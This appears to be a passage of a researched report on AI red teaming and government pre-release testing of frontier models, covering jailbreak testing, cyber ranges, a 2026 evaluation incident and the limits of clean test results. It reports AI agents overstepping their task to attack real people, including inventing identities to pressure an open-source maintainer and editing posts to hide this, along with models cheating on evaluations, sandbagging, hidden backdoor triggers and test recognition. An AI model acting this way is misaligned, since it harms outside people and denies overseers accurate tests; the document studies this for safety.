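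The laboratories report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks. Repeating the old attacks is a sensible precaution because military testers often found flaws that an earlier team had already reported. OpenAI still uses human testers, and its *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* compares models partly on requests those testers wrote. The overview also counts unnecessary refusals, so a model cannot score well by being evasive.

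Anthropic gave its automated attacker up to 400 turns to get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking tasks, and let it go back and try again whenever the model blocked it. According to SC Media's *Mythos-Level Fable Model Released to Public*, 5.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. The improvement is large, but neither figure predicts how often real misuse would succeed, because the attacker could retry after every refusal, while Anthropic can suspend a real customer's account.

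### How testing a model differs from testing software

A programmer can usually say what a program is supposed to do. Multics was supposed to stop people from reading files without permission, so a single forbidden read proved that it had a flaw. But nobody has written a complete specification of how a chatbot should answer every possible request. Developers publish general policies, and testers have to interpret them in each case.

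A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, because its developers build in some randomness. If it gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. A product that receives the question a million times will give about 1,000 harmful answers. Testers therefore need to find out whether a failure can happen and estimate how often it does.

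Some officials think people exaggerate these differences. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing. They point out that other software can also be unpredictable and dangerous. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed several patients because of a flaw that appeared only when operations happened in the wrong order. Such flaws are hard to reproduce, like the timing flaws that tiger teams found in early operating systems.

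Software testers already know how to deal with rare failures. But in most programs, variation in output is a defect or has a narrow purpose, while a chatbot can vary in almost every answer. The example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, also doesn't help with harms that require judgement. A fatal dose of radiation is clearly a failure, but people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and an explanation of a poison may be useful to a doctor but dangerous when given to someone who intends harm.

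AI models also have to be repaired differently from conventional software. Honeywell could fix a flaw in Multics by changing the faulty routine, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there is usually no line of code to correct. Developers can instead retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will make it do so. On this view, training can make jailbreaks harder to find but cannot rule them out.

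They therefore advise designers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been given. This resembles Bernard Peters's advice in 1967 to treat every user's program as hostile. It also suggests a similar remedy, controlling access outside the model with ordinary software small enough to check.

Testers of AI models also have to measure dangerous capability, meaning what harm a model could help someone do if it had no safeguards. Tiger teams had no equivalent task, because an operating system does not supply expertise in subjects such as biology. Measuring a powerful model's capability is separate from testing whether its safeguards work. Testers measure capability by trying to get the model's best performance, often with its safeguards reduced, whereas they test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past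 them.

Government institutes test both the capability of AI models and their safeguards. Two versions of one Anthropic model illustrate the difference. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it was the most capable model the company had evaluated on hacking tasks. Fable 5 is the same model with filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. A low score for Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with the model after defeating the filters.

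CSET found at a workshop in December 2024 that people often used "red teaming" both for testing a model's safeguards and for testing its capabilities. A statement such as "We red-teamed the model for biological weapons" can therefore mislead a reader. It might mean that experts failed to get past the safeguards or that the model contained little information about the subject, and only the second would be reassuring if someone stole the model.

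### The dispute over what AI red teaming should be

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its methods. Most AI products consist of a model surrounded by ordinary software. An attacker will target whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating a real attacker.

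They want AI testers to start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. Some research on jailbreaks, for instance, doesn't address whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search. They also want written rules of engagement. The company would define what testers may attack, agree when they can publish and protect them from legal action, much as safe harbour protects bug bounty hunters. The testers would keep to those limits and report what they found.

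The evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described agreeing terms in advance or scanning the surrounding system. This shows that researchers in the two fields work separately, but it is weaker evidence about companies. Microsoft's team, for example, attacks both models and the software around them, as its video case shows.

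Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view that AI differs so much from software that it needs its own bounties and disclosure centres. On this view, security methods would impose the wrong structure on a new field. They reply that security teams adapted to the internet and cloud computing, and have already dealt with flaws that nobody could fully repair, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors. Security staff block the particular attacks they can and add other layers of defence.

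*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have reduced red teaming from a way to question an organisation's plans and assumptions to a hunt for flaws in finished models. Its authors consider this a more important loss than that of security methods. They would start red teaming before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, who might suffer if the product succeeds and what it must never do. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the product's field would take part. The questioning would continue through design, data collection, development, release and maintenance until the product's retirement, and attacks on the model would be only one part of the work.

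The history supports both accounts. The Defense Science Board's red teams challenged plans, and the board warned that managers often called them in too late. The tiger teams of the 1970s looked for flaws in working machines. Most AI red teams do work similar to that of the tiger teams, although they share a name with the teams that challenged plans.

Both proposals call for testing whole systems and learning from cybersecurity. They differ mainly over who decides what the team may question. Under rules of engagement, the company that owns the product sets the scope with the testers. That works well for finding ways to break into an email assistant, but poorly for finding out whether the company should build the assistant, because a manager who has already decided to build it is unlikely to put that question in scope.

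A harsher criticism is that red teaming may reassure people without making them safer. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater". Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, summarise the paper's argument that the field lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards, and that organisations need to set goals, use realistic threat models and decide in advance what they will do about the findings. Three people who wrote the paper, including Sinha, later helped write the proposal to adopt cyber methods, so that proposal partly answers their own criticism.

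Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. The researchers identified resistance and inertia within organisations as obstacles, and found that some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. They also warned that red teaming can become a formality when it is hard to tell whether it works. The study can't establish how common this is, because the sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts.

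Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some scepticism is healthy. They reply that red teaming is useful when testers begin with realistic harms, attack the whole product and repeat the test after repairs, but that nobody should expect it to guarantee safety. Their cases show that this approach can find real problems, including at least one that developers fixed. But Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many weaknesses they found across the 100 products, or how many remained when the products went on sale. Without such numbers, an outsider can't tell how often Microsoft's testing made a product safer. The evaluators of Multics published counts of this kind in the 1980s.

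## How government institutes test AI models before release

Britain and the United States each founded a government AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that its main work stayed much the same. The American institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov links the new name to an executive order requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing.

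The developer sees the institute's test results and decides what to change. Neither institute grades models the way the NSA's centre graded operating systems under the Orange Book.

### What the agreements allow

The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had already agreed with the British institute in April to test models jointly. AISI lists the two institutes' first two joint pre-release evaluations, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1, published in December.

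On 5 May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from several agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

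The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not explain why, but one likely reason is that evaluators may have to compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons.

All of this testing is voluntary. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and a framework for testing models' hacking ability that the White House finalised in August 2026 is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. AISI also has voluntary arrangements with developers, including one with Microsoft that it announced on the same day as CAISI's.

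### Getting a model to do its best

Both institutes concentrate on harms that a government would have to deal with, mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but they may also test other subjects. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

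Testers next try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They have the developer's filters switched off, because a refusal to write an attack program shows little about whether the model could write one. They also connect the model to tools such as a command line, which turns it into an agent that can act over many steps.

Testers then have to decide how long to let the model work. They usually set this limit in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit in AISI's April 2026 tests. A lower limit would have produced a lower score for the same model, so a score means little unless the testers also publish the limit.

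Testers interpret the results by comparing them with earlier models' results and with the time a human expert would need. Digital Today reported one such comparison from AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also in April. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, a task AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours. That is roughly 70 times as fast, but the comparison covers only one task and relies on an estimate of the human time.

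The institutes give their findings to the developer and sometimes publish a report, which may come out after the model does. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

### Question sets

The cheapest kind of test is a list of questions with known answers. FedScoop's article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute and released in October 2026. The questions are about procedures that could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

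Scale ran about 30 models on the questions. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the data private because a model trained on the questions can score well without understanding any chemistry.

Scale wants DualChem to help measure "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A question set can measure this only indirectly, because a model may identify the right procedure but explain it badly, or a beginner may follow a good explanation and still fail in the lab.

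Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with people. Testers randomly divide novices into two groups and give both the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group can use the model, and the other can use ordinary web search instead. The estimated uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

Such trials are slow and need many participants. Suppose that each group has 30 people, and that 6 succeed with web search and 12 with the model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference, even though the observed rate was twice as high with the model (40% versus 20%). By the time researchers have run a large enough trial, the developer may have replaced the model.

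### Puzzles and simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test directly, because a model can attack a computer that the testers own. AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Scoring is simple, since the model either produces the text or doesn't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

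Small differences between such scores don't mean much. When AISI compared two models on its hardest tasks later that month, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. That gap is smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score since the earlier test, though the tasks may not have been quite the same.

Models can also get the hidden text in ways the puzzle's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it had run. A tester who looks only at the score would count a cheat as a success, so AISI's staff also examine transcripts of what the agent did, partly with software.

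Capture-the-flag puzzles test one skill at a time and leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that AISI moved on to building cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and had little defensive monitoring. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines where an attacker must complete a long series of steps.

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The range contains a deliberate route to the end, so testers can measure how far along it a model gets:

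| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that reached the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models by July 2026 | 28.5 of 32 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Counting the steps a model completes gives more information than counting only completed attacks. With three successes in ten attempts, a model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

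The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result does not show how well it could attack the industrial ones.

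### A Chinese model with downloadable weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone could then download and modify the model. The two institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

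Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. A model must try to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure this, but didn't have to for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

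The institutes also rate models on a single scale. Under their method, a model's odds of solving a task depend on its ability and the task's difficulty, and a gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should have ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's rating was less certain than the others' because its hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, and they had to estimate the rating from ExploitBench alone.

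The assessment is good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the American models at hacking, because the model trailed them on both the benchmark and the range. But the one attempt in which it completed The Last Ones may matter more to a small company, the kind of target the range imitates.

### Attacking the safeguards

The institutes test safeguards by giving skilled people a limited time to get past them. The testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on a whole class of forbidden requests, and record how much work it took to find. For biological misuse, this approach replaces much of the arguing over individual answers that Microsoft's red team has to do.

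AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did another released six months earlier. But AISI had found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026, it described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The time to a first jailbreak depends on who is looking for one, a problem Anderson raised about tiger teams in 1972. Attackers can also share a jailbreak once one of them finds it. The time is therefore more useful for comparing two models that the same team attacked than for predicting how long a safeguard will last in public.

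Government testers have also found ordinary security flaws. In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. Its testers found two software flaws that at first seemed useless because other defences blocked them. When the testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take over the agent's session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed the problem within one business day.

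Testers using the flaw hypothesis methodology called such combinations "beading". A question set would not have revealed this combination because the weakness was in the product around the model.

### Zero Energy

By mid-2026, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough to separate the best models. AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

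Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers are divided into separately administered corporate, management and research groups. Staff use a single login system, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. AISI did not plant a route to the target, and according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete one. A model began on a separate machine with no passwords. To succeed, it had to recover the scrambled password of the research group's main administrator, which an attacker could use to control the group's computers.

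| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, which some news reports gave simply as its time. AISI had expected that no publicly released model would solve the range in 2026.

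The models worked much as testers do under the flaw hypothesis methodology. They identified possible weaknesses, designed experiments to check them, and combined information from different machines. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The result does not prove that these models can break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises the main reasons. The range had automatic defences but no security staff to respond to an alarm. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The software lacked recent security updates, and the network was much smaller than a real company's, with no cloud services and no real users.

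The most awkward limitation was that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords but effectively began inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have stronger isolation and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

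Other choices may have held the models back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. AISI is right about the models' ability on that network, but the router error and the missing defenders made the network easier than AISI had planned.

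OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had tighter safeguards, as Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* reported. This did not address what AISI had measured, which was the model's capability with its safeguards deliberately switched off. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expected models with downloadable weights to have similar abilities during 2027.

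The range has also become much less useful for comparing models. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so testers can now compare them only on speed and cost, and a stronger model could not score higher. However, a model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 78%.

### When agents left the test

A tester who gives a model hacking tools and removes its safeguards has to stop it from attacking anyone outside the test. AISI runs its agents in sandboxes, virtual machines that isolate them from its other computers. Until the summer of 2026, it often let them use the open internet, because a human attacker would have internet access and the agents needed to download tools.

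On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluators found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

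In the most serious case, the agent researched the people who maintained the open-source project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

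AISI had given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. The agents were also trying to complete the task that AISI had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs with correct instructions. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against real people, because AISI had thought that models with alignment training would not need to be told. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

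OpenAI had a similar incident during a test the same month. An agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached four other public services, according to Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Jungco calls this a breach, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says Hugging Face fended off the attack. AISI wrote in October that its own incident was one of several in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended during evaluations. News reports described that autumn's attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry as AI-assisted cyberattacks, not as tests that went out of control.

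AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work at the end of September. Staff now have to justify any internet access, software monitors each evaluation as it runs, and designers plan for an agent that tries to go beyond its task. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and monitored the models' actions separately.

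Clearer instructions reduce unauthorized attacks by AI models but aren't enough to prevent them. In September, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra tasks in a simulation where it could attack open-source projects outside its assignment. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model attacked them in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions left internet use open, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it. At the lower rate, a batch of 122 runs would still have about a 39% chance of including at least one attack.

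Testing a model without internet access is much safer, but it can make a failure hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may only lack a tool that a real attacker would quickly download. The Astra models succeeded offline, so this problem did not arise with them.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

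Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has therefore caused a control incident even if it hasn't broken into anything. But if an attacker tricked the agent into paying, for example through a prompt injection, the agencies count the payment as instructed and not as a control incident in itself.

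AISI's July incident fits the agencies' definition, which includes limits that are only implied. Some of the later agents, however, were using instructions that an earlier agent had left for them on a public website. The agencies exclude actions that an "adversarial source" directed, but do not make clear whether another agent in the same test can be one.

The ten practices fall into five stages. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later ones:

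| Stage | Main advice |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, restrict network connections to an approved list, and build a way to stop agents quickly |
| Detect | Define where each agent may go, plant markers that reveal an agent outside those bounds, and attack the monitoring to see whether it works |
| Respond | Shut agents down after unintended activity or if the monitoring fails, and preserve the model and its environment as evidence |
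| Recover | Check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting |
| Report | Tell the people affected, meet any legal duty to notify the government, share details voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate |

Much of this is standard security practice, but testers now also have to treat their own tool as a possible intruder. Karger and Schell followed rules of engagement when they attacked Multics, and the agencies now want operators to write such rules into an agent's instructions. But they don't rely on the agent to follow those rules, and they tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. In Zero Energy, for example, AISI missed the router error in its own review, and the models used it.

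The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems test the containment by attacking it before anyone relies on it. They would use AI attackers only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems. They also want outside auditors to examine the controls and senior managers to approve the risk before a run starts or resumes. AISI had already said in its report that it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident.

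These practices would have addressed the main causes of the July incident, which were open internet access, missing instructions and monitoring not built for the evaluation. They are much less specific about how severe an incident must be before each step applies, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, after workshop participants warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can react.

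## What a test proves when it finds nothing

When testers find no flaws, the system may have none, or they may have missed some. Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that a tiger team could show that vulnerabilities exist but could not prove that there were none. In 2002 they added that a clean result shows only that that particular team failed to find any. Irvine, in *Security*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs. To show that, a tester would have to try every possible input in every state the program can reach.

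Weissman agreed that penetration testing cannot show that a system is flawless, but argued that it can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. If four experts with the source code spend six months on a system and fail to break in, a lone amateur without the code will probably fail too. The owner still learns little about whether a foreign intelligence service with more people and more time could break in. The bound also falls as tools improve, because an amateur with a good AI agent may now do what only an expert could at the time of the test.

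### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that every trial passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% if p is more than about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, that limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

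In the Multics hardware tests, for example, Karger and Schell's program ran each of its 22 tests between 2,108 and 3,526 times and detected no component failures, so the 3/n limit on the failure rate for each test is roughly 0.09% to 0.14%. But the design error in the same hardware let a suitably arranged program past the permission check every time. The limit didn't rule this out because it applies to uses that resemble the trials, and an attacker looks for the rare case and then repeats it.

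Near-identical trials cause another error. If a tester's 3,000 trials are 30 questions asked 100 times each, the tester has sampled only 30 questions, and up to about 10% of similar questions could still draw a bad answer. Both errors make the system look safer than it is.

Hiring more teams helps, but less than it would if they found flaws independently. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, five independent teams will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Real teams read the same papers and use the same tools, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are of a familiar kind that each team finds 60% of the time, and no team ever finds the other half. Each team still finds 30% of the flaws on average, but all five now miss a randomly chosen flaw about 51% of the time. If teams deliberately try different approaches, the chance that they all miss a flaw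 can fall below 17%.

The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both have missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If its 15 flaws are also a quarter of the total, there would be 60 flaws. The two teams have found 30 different flaws, so another 30 would remain.

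This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams usually find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 10 flaws in common, the same calculation gives a total of 30, leaving only 5 to find. The estimate is too high if the teams divide the system between them, because they then have little chance of finding the same flaws.

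### Low scores on capability tests

Testers who measure a model's dangerous capabilities face the same problem when the model fails a task. Passing without cheating proves that the model can do the task, but it may fail only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do.

Better elicitation has sometimes raised such scores sharply. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Google's Project Zero team revisited a set of tests on which language models had been poor at exploiting memory errors. The team gave models a debugger, a code browser and several attempts, and let them reason at length. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group. Anyone relying on the earlier scores would have badly underestimated what those models could do.

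Testers can partly guard against this by checking whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as Claude Mythos Preview's was in AISI's April 2026 tests. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, although a new tool could still raise it.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could underperform on tests of dangerous capability, either because people told it to or by its own choice. It might choose to do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Testers would then take the low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

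### Flaws that wait for a trigger

These calculations all assume that testers have some chance of finding the flaw. Irvine imagines a login program that gives full control to anyone who enters a secret name and password of eight characters each. There are about 10³⁸ combinations, so a billion machines each trying 10 million a second would need more than 10¹⁴ years to try them all. Reading the code may not reveal the flaw either, because the imagined attacker encrypts the name and password and hides the mechanism in the sound card driver.

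For the same reason, testing missed Karger and Schell's Multics trap door, which had a 72-bit key. They later called testing by authorised hackers "utterly useless" for finding malicious software with a secret trigger.

Researchers have since deliberately built triggers into language models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model to behave well on prompts that had drawn out its bad behaviour without the trigger. The model learned to misbehave only when the real trigger appeared, so it looked safer in tests but was still dangerous. Trying a different year is easy, unlike guessing a 72-bit key, but a tester would first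 have to suspect that the year mattered.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, further training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. The researchers in both studies had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. Their results show that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but not that any released model has one.

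### Models that recognise a test

A model could also use the test itself as a trigger, behaving well when it thinks someone is testing it and differently otherwise. This would require the model to tell tests from real use, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which two AISI researchers co-wrote, showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing gives 0.50 and perfect sorting gives 1.00. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

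This ability is itself easy to underestimate. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same few questions, while Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower when given the same questions as the others.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that this rate rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models. Such rates depend heavily on the test. In another Apollo study, cited by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this in up to a third of runs. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

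Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with downloadable weights. Every model had a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it knew about the test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers did give one. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

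It's less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described training that cut covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

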